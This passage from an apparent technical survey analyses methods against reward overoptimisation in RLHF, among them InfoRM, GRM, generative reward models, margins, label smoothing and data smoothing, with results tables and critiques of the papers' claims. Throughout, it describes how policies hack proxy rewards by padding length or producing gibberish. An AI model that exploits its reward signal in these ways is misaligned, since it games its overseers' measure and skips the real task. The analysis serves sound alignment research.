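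The 2025 extension replaces the CSI with the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response lies from the reference policy's average in S, relative to the spread of reference responses in that direction. The new index is the share of responses so far from the average that, if reference responses are normally distributed, fewer than 1% of them should lie as far out.

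The extension also adds a penalty, IBL, to policy training. It lowers each response's reward by γ times the response's Mahalanobis distance from the average, so with γ at 0.1, a response four units away loses 0.4. Like the KL penalty, IBL penalises drift, but it measures drift in S instead of in token probabilities. It leaves the trained reward model unchanged. Miao and colleagues derive IBL as a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning, which optimises the policy against the worst reward function consistent with the data. The derivation assumes that the reward is a linear function of S, although InfoRM's decoder is a nonlinear network. It also assumes that preferred and rejected responses have the same distribution in S, which cannot be exactly true if S predicts which response wins.

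### A decline on harmless prompts

The extension tested InfoRM on four policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of helpful and harmless prompts. GPT-4 compared each policy with its reference policy throughout training. On helpful prompts, InfoRM's win rate showed no late decline, so those runs are again censored. On harmless prompts, it fell in the later stages, so the peak lies within those runs. InfoRM therefore does not prevent overoptimisation in general. Adding IBL suppressed most of the decline.

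The results against a KL penalty also differed on the harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM, without IBL, won and lost against a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

| Policy | Helpful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 – 9.9 | 34.9 – 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 – 12.1 | 25.1 – 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 – 9.1 | 37.6 – 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 – 14.7 | 29.7 – 37.8 |

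InfoRM beat the ensembles and weight averaging on all four policies, but on harmless prompts it lost to the ordinary KL penalty with Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and colleagues still conclude that it consistently outperforms existing reward-modelling methods. Part of its large lead on helpful prompts apparently comes from a KL coefficient that was too strong for them. With Llama3-8B, InfoRM beat the standard reward model by 40.5% to 20.1% when the standard model had no KL penalty, and by 63.1% to 12.1% when it had one, so the penalty seems to have made the baseline worse.

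With Llama2-7B, Miao and colleagues used the Mahalanobis index to stop training with the standard reward model early. The resulting policy was better than the one trained with a KL penalty, so the penalised policy fell short of the best that the standard reward model could produce. Beating the penalised policy therefore does not prove that InfoRM has a higher peak. To show that, InfoRM would have to beat the best checkpoint of the standard run, preferably under best-of-n as well, where differences in training speed have no effect.

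### Which features survive compression

The case for InfoRM holds only if the policy exploits features that are irrelevant to quality, those features are useless for predicting annotators' choices, and discarding them makes the reward model more reliable on the responses the policy learns to write.

The argument is strongest for features that fit the labels by accident. A reward model trained on limited data can learn patterns that match only a few mislabelled pairs. A penalty on information discourages this, which would explain why InfoRM did so well with a quarter of the labels flipped. If Gao and colleagues interpret their curves correctly, however, less noise should make gold reward rise faster but not prevent its later fall.

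Length is a harder case because it often does predict the labels. Annotators tend to prefer detailed answers, and detailed answers are longer. Suppose the best prediction of their choices is quality plus 0.3 times length, with both measured in standard deviations. In the simplest case, with normally distributed features and a linear prediction, the ideal compressed representation is a noisy copy of that sum, so length keeps the same weight relative to quality. A good answer of average length (quality 1, length 0) scores 1.0, and a mediocre one padded to four standard deviations above average (quality 0, length 4) scores 1.2. Compression may shrink both scores, but the padded answer still scores higher. The bottleneck removes information that doesn't predict the label, so it doesn't filter out a spurious feature that predicts it well.

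Miao and colleagues report that policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained with the standard reward model, which they take as evidence that the bottleneck filters out length. But they compare the policies after equal numbers of training steps, and a policy that has moved less from the reference will usually have lengthened its responses less. In the extension, adding IBL shortened responses further. Since IBL only discourages drift and removes nothing from the reward model, shorter responses are not enough to show that the reward model has stopped rewarding length.

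Compression could also discard information that the reward model will need later. If no response in the preference data is gibberish, a feature that detects gibberish carries no information about the labels, so keeping it does not improve the training objective. Optimisation may then lead the policy to write gibberish that the reward model can no longer recognise. The outliers that Miao and colleagues found suggest that the bottleneck does not discard all such information at β = 0.1, because repetitive and off-topic responses still looked unusual in S. Text-generation losses instead address this risk by preserving general information in the hidden state.

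Miao and colleagues also cite a theoretical bound in which less information in S means a smaller gap between training error and error on new examples. (The printed bound contains the logarithm of the mutual information. This is probably a misprint, because the logarithm is negative when the mutual information is below one nat.) The bound assumes that the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Overoptimisation happens when the policy's responses have moved away from that distribution, so the bound doesn't cover it.

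### Penalising a named feature

If compression keeps a spurious feature because it predicts the labels, a developer can name the feature and penalise the reward model for depending on it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) does this with a variant of the bottleneck objective. Training maximises the information that the predicted preference carries about the responses and minimises the information it carries about a chosen bias attribute, such as which response is longer. An extra head is trained to predict that attribute from the model's hidden state, and its loss guides the debiasing. If the hidden state held no information about the attribute, no reward computed from it could depend on the attribute.

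Requiring complete independence is too strict when the attribute is related to real quality. If longer answers are better on average, a perfect reward model's scores will correlate with length, and the penalty would make that model worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports earlier findings that attempts to remove length bias often overcorrect and harm later performance. Its narrower aim is that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same. Mathematics questions suit this test because an answer can be very short or padded to several hundred words and still be correct. A reward model fails if padding alone leads it to prefer a wrong answer.

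Other methods correct the reward model's output score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to learn how reward varies with length, without assuming the relationship is linear. It reports better benchmark results with best-of-n and with DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

A correction may remove the correlation between reward and length across a dataset without removing it among responses to the same prompt, which are the only responses that best-of-n compares. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On the instruction benchmark AlpacaEval, the overall correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts it became stronger for three of four leading reward models, now in favour of shorter responses. The correction also worsened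 best-of-n selection in two cases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the within-prompt correlation became stronger for all four models, in favour of longer responses. A low average correlation is therefore poor evidence that a policy can no longer exploit length, and it is no evidence of a higher peak.

Naming features also takes more work as the list grows. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts selected neurons when the reward model scores a response, and handles five types of bias at once. There were seven options for how many neurons to adjust for each type, so the search space had 7⁵, or 16,807, combinations. A policy under strong optimisation may still find a bias that nobody has listed.

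### Rewards built from non-negative parts

Another approach makes the features themselves sparse and separate, so that the model can drop a spurious one without the developer naming it. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, object that bottleneck methods leave the notion of relevance implicit and often fail to separate what a response means from incidental features. Their reward is a sum of K products:

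r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ is the strength of one factor in a particular response, and each Φ is the weight of that factor, which is the same for all responses. Neither can be negative. If a response has strengths of 2, 0 and 0.5 on three factors with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0, its reward is 2. The third factor has a weight of zero, so it cannot affect the reward of any response.

Training closely resembles InfoRM's. The language model's hidden state determines a probability distribution for each θ, and the loss combines the Bradley-Terry term with KL penalties that pull the distributions towards a prior. InfoRM's prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. Duan and colleagues use Gamma distributions, which cover only positive numbers and can favour values close to zero, and they penalise both the shared weights and the individual strengths. Sparse strengths should separate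 the factors within a response, and sparse weights should remove factors that are not useful across the dataset. Duan and colleagues report that the method substantially reduces overoptimisation and holds up better than strong baselines when the data distribution changes.

Sparsity does not solve the problem of length bias, because a length factor that predicts the labels well improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. It may make the bias easier to see, and a developer who finds a factor that tracks length can set its weight to zero. Non-negativity prevents any factor from subtracting from the reward, so the model can penalise a flaw only by giving the response less credit on other factors. It also bounds the reward below but not above, so a policy that learns to inflate one positively weighted factor can keep raising its score.

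## Text-generation losses that preserve hidden states

Text-generation losses take the opposite approach to InfoRM's compression. They train the reward model to keep writing text while it learns to score, so that its hidden states retain the general features of language learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, call their version the Generalizable Reward Model, or GRM. (Other papers use the same abbreviation for generative reward models, which are a different design.)

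### How a new head distorts old features

The scalar head of a reward model usually starts with random weights, and training it to score quality also changes the layers beneath it.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan et al., 2022) used a simplified linear network to show why fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Gradients change the features only along directions in which the training data varies. The head adapts to the changed features, but unfamiliar inputs still produce features close to the old ones, so the head's predictions for those inputs are less accurate.

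Suppose true quality is helpfulness plus coherence, and pretraining has produced a single feature that weights the two equally. In every preference pair, the two responses are equally coherent and differ only in helpfulness. If only the head trains, it rescales the whole feature, so the two weights stay equal. If the feature trains too, in small steps from a head weight of zero, its weight on helpfulness grows but its weight on coherence doesn't change. When the reward's overall weight on helpfulness reaches 1, its overall weight on coherence is only 0.79. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing scores apart, and when the overall helpfulness weight reaches 3, the coherence weight is 1.59, about half of what it should be. The model still ranks every training pair correctly, but it penalises incoherent responses too little, and a policy can exploit that.

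Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten image datasets. Training the whole network instead of only the head raised average accuracy on familiar data from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar data from 66% to 59%. In their theory, training the head first and then the whole network helps, but stopping early does not. In the experiments, this two-stage training raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by 10 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. These results depend on the pretrained features being good and the unfamiliar data being very different from the familiar data. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) adds that training the head only partway to convergence in the first stage can work best, because some change to the features may be useful.

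The evidence of distortion is thinner for reward models. Yang and colleagues compared a standard reward model with one whose language model they froze, training only a head on top. With 8,000 preference pairs, the frozen model did better on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (68.8% against 65.1%), but the two were level on MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chatbot answers. With 40,000 pairs or more, the frozen model was worse on both. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that the size of the base model also matters. With 400,000 pairs, freezing slightly improved an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unfamiliar data but clearly reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's. This fits the theory if the larger model started with better features.

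### Two heads and three losses

GRM keeps the language model's original output layer, the language head, and adds a reward head that reads the same hidden states. The training loss is

L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, and L_text is a loss on the text the language head would generate. The reward and language heads share the layers beneath them, so a change that improves the scores but ruins the model's ability to write raises the total loss. Only the reward head is needed after training. The default α is 0.01.

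Yang and colleagues tried three versions of L_text. The simplest comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model to give example responses a higher probability. The other two come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Write π for the probabilities from the language head, π₀ for those of the original model, and λ for a constant, here 0.1. The losses for one pair are

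DPO: −log σ(λ log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − λ log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

DPO without a reference model: −log σ(λ log[π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)])

SFT: −log σ(λ log π(y⁺|x))

Dropping the reference model saves memory, since π₀ is a second full-sized network. The SFT version also ignores the rejected response. It differs from the usual SFT loss, −log π(y⁺|x), only so that the same settings work for all three versions. For a response with a log probability of −100, the usual loss is 100 and this version is almost exactly 10. With α at 0.01, it adds about 0.1 to a total in which the Bradley-Terry loss starts at 0.69, so the regulariser is light but not negligible. In tests of different weights, accuracy on unfamiliar data was worse both with α at 0 and with α at 0.1, so it apparently helps to let the hidden states adapt somewhat.

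### Deriving the losses from an adversarial policy

Yang and colleagues motivate these losses with a game between the reward model and a policy that tries to exploit it:

minimise over r: L_reward(r) + γ · max over π of { E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) }

The reward model has to fit the preference data while leaving the policy little to gain, and γ sets how much the second aim counts. The inner problem is the usual KL-regularised objective, so its exact solution is

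π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = λ log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

Substituting this into the inner objective cancels the log ratios, and the policy can achieve at most the average of λ log Z(x) over prompts.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it cannot be computed directly. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so r(x, y) − λ log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] equals λ log Z(x) for any response y. Yang and colleagues average this expression over the preferred responses in the data and set the reward's zero point so that those responses have an average reward of zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss allows. Apart from a constant, this leaves −λ times the average of log π*(y⁺|x), which is the SFT loss for the policy π*, scaled by λ. With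 this zero point, the penalty measures how far optimisation could raise the reward above that of the preferred responses, so it discourages reward models that allow a large increase.

Substituting the same expression for r into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel and only the log ratios remain. Yang and colleagues split the Bradley-Terry loss into two parts, weighted 1 − α and α, and rewrite the part with the smaller weight as a DPO loss.

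### Where the derivation and the method part ways

In the derivation, π* is the policy implied by the reward, so an SFT loss on π* restricts the reward directly. GRM instead applies the loss to a separate language head, which could assign high probabilities to good text even while the reward head gave gibberish a high score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they relax the link between the two and rely on the shared hidden states to preserve some of it. The pessimism of the original game is therefore not guaranteed in GRM.

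The DPO term has an even weaker basis. For π*, the DPO loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss, so rewriting part of the Bradley-Terry loss as a DPO loss adds no regularisation. The DPO term becomes a separate constraint only when the language head replaces π*. Yang and colleagues suggest that the SFT version may have worked better because the two terms are derived differently.

The results of two additional experiments are easier to explain if GRM works by preserving features than if it works by making the reward pessimistic. The first replaced the language head with a term that raised the scores of preferred responses. This is closer in form to the derivation, but it made little difference with 400,000 pairs and none overall with 40,000. It is not a fair test of the adversarial idea, because the term had to omit Z(x), the only part that penalises high scores on other responses. The second trained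 the language head on general text from the web, scientific papers and books, which has no role in the adversarial game. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well as training it on the preferred responses (79.2% against 79.8% on HHH-Alignment). With 40,000 pairs it did worse (74.5% against 78.7%), but still beat the standard model's 70.3%.

Keeping the reward separate from the language head may even be an advantage. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives how training on one response changes the reward of another when the reward comes from the model's own token probabilities. The change depends on the responses' specific tokens as well as their hidden states, so a preference could transfer poorly to a paraphrase.

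*HAF-RM* (2024) is a close variant with the same structure but a different rationale. It treats the shared layers as an internal model of preferences, with one output layer that turns it into a reward and another that turns it into a policy, and trains both.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B reward models on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. Of the three test sets, only the Unified-Feedback one resembles the training data.

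| Reward model | Unified-Feedback, 400K | HHH-Alignment, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K | Unified-Feedback, 40K | HHH-Alignment, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM with DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
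| GRM with DPO, no reference | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| GRM with SFT | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

GRM with SFT gained 6.4 percentage points on HHH-Alignment when trained on 400,000 pairs and 8.4 when trained on 40,000. With 40,000 pairs, it beat the standard model trained on 400,000 on both unfamiliar test sets. Its gains on familiar data were much smaller. The ensemble was slightly better than GRM on MT-Bench with 400,000 pairs, although Yang and colleagues write that GRM consistently outperforms the baselines. They also tested margin and label-smoothing losses, but neither helped reliably.

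The default GRM's reward head has two layers instead of the standard model's one, but this difference is unlikely to be the main cause of the improvement. GRM did worse with α at 0, and a version with a single-layer head still beat the standard model on RewardBench. With Mistral-7B as the base, that version raised the average score from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000 pairs and from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000.

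### Best-of-n and PPO against a gold model

For the overoptimisation tests, the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback. Yang and colleagues used it to label 20,000 pairs, then trained Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B proxies on those pairs. The policy was Gemma-2B in every run.

The best-of-n test used up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, a KL distance of 5 nats. With some of the baselines, gold reward levelled off or fell beyond 4 nats (about 147 responses per prompt), while with GRM it was still rising at 5 nats. For the 7-billion-parameter proxies, gold reward reached about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the standard reward model, both measured relative to the reference policy's average.

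This is good evidence that GRM has a higher peak. The GRM run ended before its score peaked, so 1.5 is a lower bound on its maximum, and that is already about three times the standard model's peak. Slower movement away from the initial policy cannot explain the difference in a best-of-n test, and neither can a later peak of the same height. However, the result depends on the gold model being unbiased between the two models. The gold model comes from the same Mistral-7B family as the larger proxies, and GRM is designed to preserve its base model's features, so some of GRM's extra agreement with the gold model could reflect shared features rather than more accurate scoring.

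The PPO runs lasted one pass over 20,000 prompts with no KL penalty. With the standard reward model, gold reward began to fall early while proxy reward kept rising. With GRM, both rose until the end of the run, so the peak in gold reward is again unknown. Gold reward may also not have fallen because the policy moved away from its starting point more slowly. With the 2-billion-parameter proxies, GPT-4o preferred the final GRM policy in 68 of 100 comparisons and the final standard policy in 27. With the larger proxies, the counts were 73 and 21. As in the InfoRM experiments, comparing final policies exaggerates the difference, because the standard ones had already declined.

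The written examples illustrate the decline. When asked how to get a simple kite into the air, the policy trained on the lowest score from an ensemble kept repeating the same nonsense words, while the GRM policy gave step-by-step instructions. But the policy trained on the ensemble's average score also gave a good answer.

With a quarter of the labels flipped, most baselines overoptimised more severely, but gold reward with GRM peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly afterwards. This suggests that GRM allows a wider window for stopping optimisation, at least over the range tested.

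### Reruns by other researchers

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated these tests with the same gold model, the same policy and 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, and its results were less favourable to GRM. Under PPO, gold reward rose quickly with GRM and then declined. With the standard model, it started more slowly but declined in much the same way. Under best-of-n with the 2-billion-parameter proxy, gold reward rose slowly and levelled off with GRM, but fell with the standard model. GRM may still have had the higher peak in both cases, but the PPO result shows that a policy can overoptimise against it within an ordinary training run.

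Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on a different dataset, Skywork80K, while keeping the prompts from Unified-Feedback. With the smaller GRM, gold reward then fell as the number of best-of-n samples grew, although it still rose under PPO. Neither GRM nor the standard model showed clear overoptimisation when the proxies had 7 billion parameters. They describe GRM's training as unstable and sensitive to α, because the two losses conflict. They were testing GRM as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully, but a developer with new data would face the same tuning problem.

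One method uses a second head, as GRM does, but trains it to predict separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The second head's squared error is added to the Bradley-Terry loss. Gold reward rose throughout all the runs with this model, even when only the ordinary head supplied the training reward. This suggests that an auxiliary task can protect the shared features without involving text generation. However, the method needs additional labelled data, which GRM does not. These runs also ended before any decline in gold reward.

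Wang, Gan and colleagues tested the SFT regulariser on newer base models, with 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table shows average accuracy.

| Base model and training | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with SFT loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, standard | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, with SFT loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |

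The regulariser helped the larger model on all three test sets and hurt the smaller one on all three. The same regularisation weight may not suit both models, but the result shows that GRM can't be relied on to improve every model with its default settings.

### Reward models that keep only the language head

A generative reward model avoids the random head altogether. It is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and writes its verdict as text, so the output layer from pretraining does the judging. In GRAM, the model of Wang, Gan and colleagues, the verdict is a single token, A or B. To score one response y, GRAM compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages the probabilities:

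r(x, y) = ½ [P(A | x, y, y_ref) + P(B | x, y_ref, y)]

Before training on any preference labels, the model learns to write pairs of responses to each prompt. It then trains on the labelled pairs with label smoothing.

On RewardBench, GRAM scored 85.1%, a plain generative model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.0%, and the scalar model regularised with the SFT loss scored 77.4%. On Unified-Feedback pairs, which resemble the training data, the regularised scalar model scored highest at 72.7%, followed by GRAM at 70.4% and the plain generative model at 66.8%. The generative format seems to fit the training distribution less closely but give better results on other data.

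In best-of-n tests with up to 244 samples, the baselines' gold reward fell beyond a KL divergence of 3 nats, while GRAM's did not. GRAM's gold reward also kept rising under PPO. GRAM's reward always lies between 0 and 1 and measures improvement over a reference response. Either property could stabilise training by itself, so the PPO result has several possible causes. After PPO, GPT-4 preferred the GRAM policy to a fixed baseline system in 12.6% of comparisons, compared with 5.3% for the policy from the SFT-regularised scalar model and 4.6% for the policy before PPO. In this test, GRM's regulariser barely improved the policy.

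Generative models can also reason before they give a verdict. *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports the same contrast under PPO, with the baselines' gold rewards declining early, and attributes GRAM-R²'s greater resistance to its written reasoning. Reasoning takes a lot of computation when a policy needs millions of scores. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to give either an immediate verdict or a reasoned one, depending on its confidence, and reports using 22.5% fewer tokens. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training usually checks only the verdict, so a model can earn full reward for a correct choice that follows from a poor critique.

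Scalar reward models are still competitive with generative ones. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares the two kinds on five benchmarks. The best generative model averaged 79.4%, while Skywork-Reward-8B, a scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged 76.5%. But Skywork-Reward-8B led on RewardBench, by 93.9% to 91.8%, and had a higher average than several other generative models. These scores measure accuracy on fixed pairs, so they don't show which kind of model has the higher peak under optimisation.

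### Preserving features and compressing them

GRM and InfoRM seem to contradict each other, because GRM trains hidden states to contain enough information to write fluent text, while InfoRM penalises information that does not help predict the annotator's choice. The two losses would conflict directly if applied to the same vector, since most of what a model needs to predict the next word has no bearing on which response the annotator prefers.

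GRM's text-generation loss could be combined with InfoRM's bottleneck, because the loss acts on the hidden state itself while InfoRM compresses a small representation computed from it. The combined model could keep rich hidden states and pass only a compressed version to the reward head. The text-generation loss would limit distortion of the features, and the bottleneck would limit how many of them the reward could use. This combination appears to be untested.

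Such a model might still fail on gibberish, and so might GRM without a bottleneck. Preserving a feature keeps it available to the reward head but does not determine how the head uses it. If no training pair compares gibberish with a coherent response, the Bradley-Terry loss does not train the head to penalise gibberish. GRM also leaves length available to the reward head, and its loss does not directly control how much the size of the hidden-state vectors varies between responses. Preserved features can help a reward model generalise from its training comparisons, but correcting failures that never appear in those comparisons would require new preference data or a direct constraint on the scores.

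## Margins, label smoothing and calibration

The Bradley-Terry loss treats every preference as equally strong and every label as correct. Adding a margin pushes the two responses' scores further apart when the preference is clearer. Label smoothing does almost the opposite, because it keeps the model's predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. Calibration is a property of the trained model, whose predicted probabilities should match how often annotators choose each response. All three concern confidence and are easy to confuse, but a loss that improves one can make another worse.

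### One pair under each loss

Write Δ for the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The pair used earlier scored 1.2 and 0.4, so Δ is 0.8 and the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.69. Most of the methods in use make one of three changes to the loss:

margin m: −log σ(Δ − m), with slope −(1 − σ(Δ − m))

weight w: −w · log σ(Δ), with slope −w · (1 − σ(Δ))

soft label q: −q · log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−Δ), with slope σ(Δ) − q

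A margin makes the reward model train as if the gap between the two responses' rewards were smaller than it is. A weight makes a pair count for more in the loss. A soft label of 0.7 trains the model to predict that the preferred response wins only 70% of the time. Label smoothing gives every pair the same soft label, often 0.9.

| Loss | Value for the pair | Slope | Gap at which the slope is zero |
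|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.37 | −0.31 | None |
| Margin of 2 | 1.46 | −0.77 | None |
| Weight of 2 | 0.74 | −0.62 | None |
| Label smoothing, q = 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.21 | 2.20 |
| Soft label, q = 0.7 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.85 |

Training with a margin or a weight never stops widening the gap Δ between the two responses' scores. A soft label q sets a finite target for the gap, log(q / (1 − q)), and pulls the scores back together once the gap exceeds it. The soft-label loss equals −log σ(Δ) + (1 − q)Δ, which is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the gap. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes smoothing as weakening every pair's gradient by the same amount, but this is true only when the gap is below the target.

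The losses also differ in calibration, as margins make a reward model overconfident and label smoothing makes it underconfident. Suppose 70% of annotators would choose the preferred response in this pair. With enough labels, a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns a reward gap of 0.85 and predicts exactly 70%. A margin of 2, applied whichever response wins, raises the prediction to 91%, and label smoothing lowers it to 66%.

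Margins and label smoothing can also change the scale of the scores. Under PPO, a margin can therefore make the policy drift faster, and smoothing can make it drift more slowly, even if the ranking of responses stays the same. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so a change of scale alone doesn't affect it.

### Margins and smoothing in practice

Meta used a margin to train the reward models for Llama 2 (2023). Its annotators rated how much better the preferred response was, and the margin grew with that rating. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites Meta's finding that the margin improved accuracy mainly on pairs that are easy to tell apart. Strong optimisation depends more on hard comparisons, such as choosing among the best few of a thousand responses. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished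 with scale. One plausible reason is that annotators agree more often about clear differences, so a large dataset already shows how strong the preferences are.

Two later papers, one by Yang and colleagues, who developed GRM, and one by Xie and colleagues, used margins and label smoothing as baselines for their own methods. Both took the margins from the ratings in Unified-Feedback. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench. The runs with 80,000 pairs are from Xie and colleagues, and the others are from Yang and colleagues.

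| Base model and training pairs | Standard | Margin | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 40K | 64.5 | 66.1 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-2B, 80K | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-2B, 400K | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 80K | 75.2 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 40K | 68.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 |
| Mistral-7B, 400K | 76.3 | 74.5 | 76.3 |

Neither margins nor label smoothing helps consistently. The largest differences are in the Reasoning category, where, with Mistral-7B and 40,000 pairs, the standard model scored 57.9%, the margin model 43.6% and the smoothed model 79.7%. The results vary so much between set-ups that they are weak evidence for or against either loss.

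The results on other test sets were also mixed. With 400,000 pairs, the margin raised Gemma-2B's accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 75.0%, but with 40,000 pairs it lowered it from 70.3% to 69.8%. Label smoothing lowered it in both cases, by 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points. (The smoothing formula that Yang and colleagues print applies the same log-sigmoid to both terms, which would only multiply the Bradley-Terry loss by 0.8. This is presumably a misprint.)

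The margin did better in the best-of-n tests of Yang and colleagues, where it made the reward model more robust to optimisation, though less so than GRM did. A change of scale cannot explain this, so the margin must have improved the ranking of some responses. But a margin also gives the reward model the size of each preference, which the standard loss doesn't use. The benefit may come from that information rather than from the form of the loss, and a developer whose annotators record only a choice would not have it.

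### Finding the wrong labels

Annotators often disagree. Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 73% among OpenAI's labellers. To estimate which labels are wrong, they trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, each in a different random order, and defined each pair's preference strength as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The strength was 9.16 for a pair in which one response refused to reveal a singer's home address and the other gave it, and 0.003 for a pair of similar questions about a running routine. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, which means that the models on average gave the rejected response a higher score, even though they had trained on those labels.

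GPT-4's judgements suggest that the models were usually right. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Wang, Zheng and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than chance, and flipping the labels in that data made them much better. Models trained on the next two tenths had accuracy near chance. The tenth with the highest strength wasn't the most useful, because the training loss fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose. Label smoothing helped with these pairs by keeping the model from fitting superficial differences.

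They also used preference strength as an adaptive margin. Their printed formula puts the margin outside the log-sigmoid, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, so this too is probably a misprint. Inside the sigmoid, a strongly negative margin almost eliminates a pair's effect on training. For one pair with a strength of −5.86, the slope of the loss at a reward gap of zero would be −0.003 instead of the usual −0.5. An adaptive margin should therefore protect the model from wrong labels, but the model trained with only a margin puzzlingly overfitted the noise about as much as the standard model.

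In their policy experiments, Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PPO with no KL penalty. KL distance rose sharply and erratically late in training with the standard and margin-only reward models, but grew steadily with the three models trained with suspicious labels flipped or smoothed. GPT-4 then compared the final policies on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. The modified reward models gave clearly better results on harmful prompts and a smaller improvement on helpful ones. These comparisons of final policies don't establish a higher peak, but one is plausible because correcting labels changes which responses the reward model scores higher.

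### Rarely compared responses

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, blame overoptimisation on comparisons that appear too rarely in the data. In their example, three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times, but A with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as C's score rises, so no finite score minimises it. A long enough training run will rank C first, and a policy optimised against these scores will end with a true reward of zero.

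Short training avoids the problem. After one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A wins about 731 of its comparisons with B, for a net total of about 462, while C's net total cannot exceed 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest this helps explain why developers get good results from a single pass over the data. But one step leaves the scores far from their true values.

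Iterative data smoothing (IDS) is meant to allow longer training. After each pass, it moves every label towards the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · σ(Δ)

With β at 0.7 and a gap of 0.8, a label of 1 becomes 0.78, and the slope shrinks from −0.31 to −0.09.

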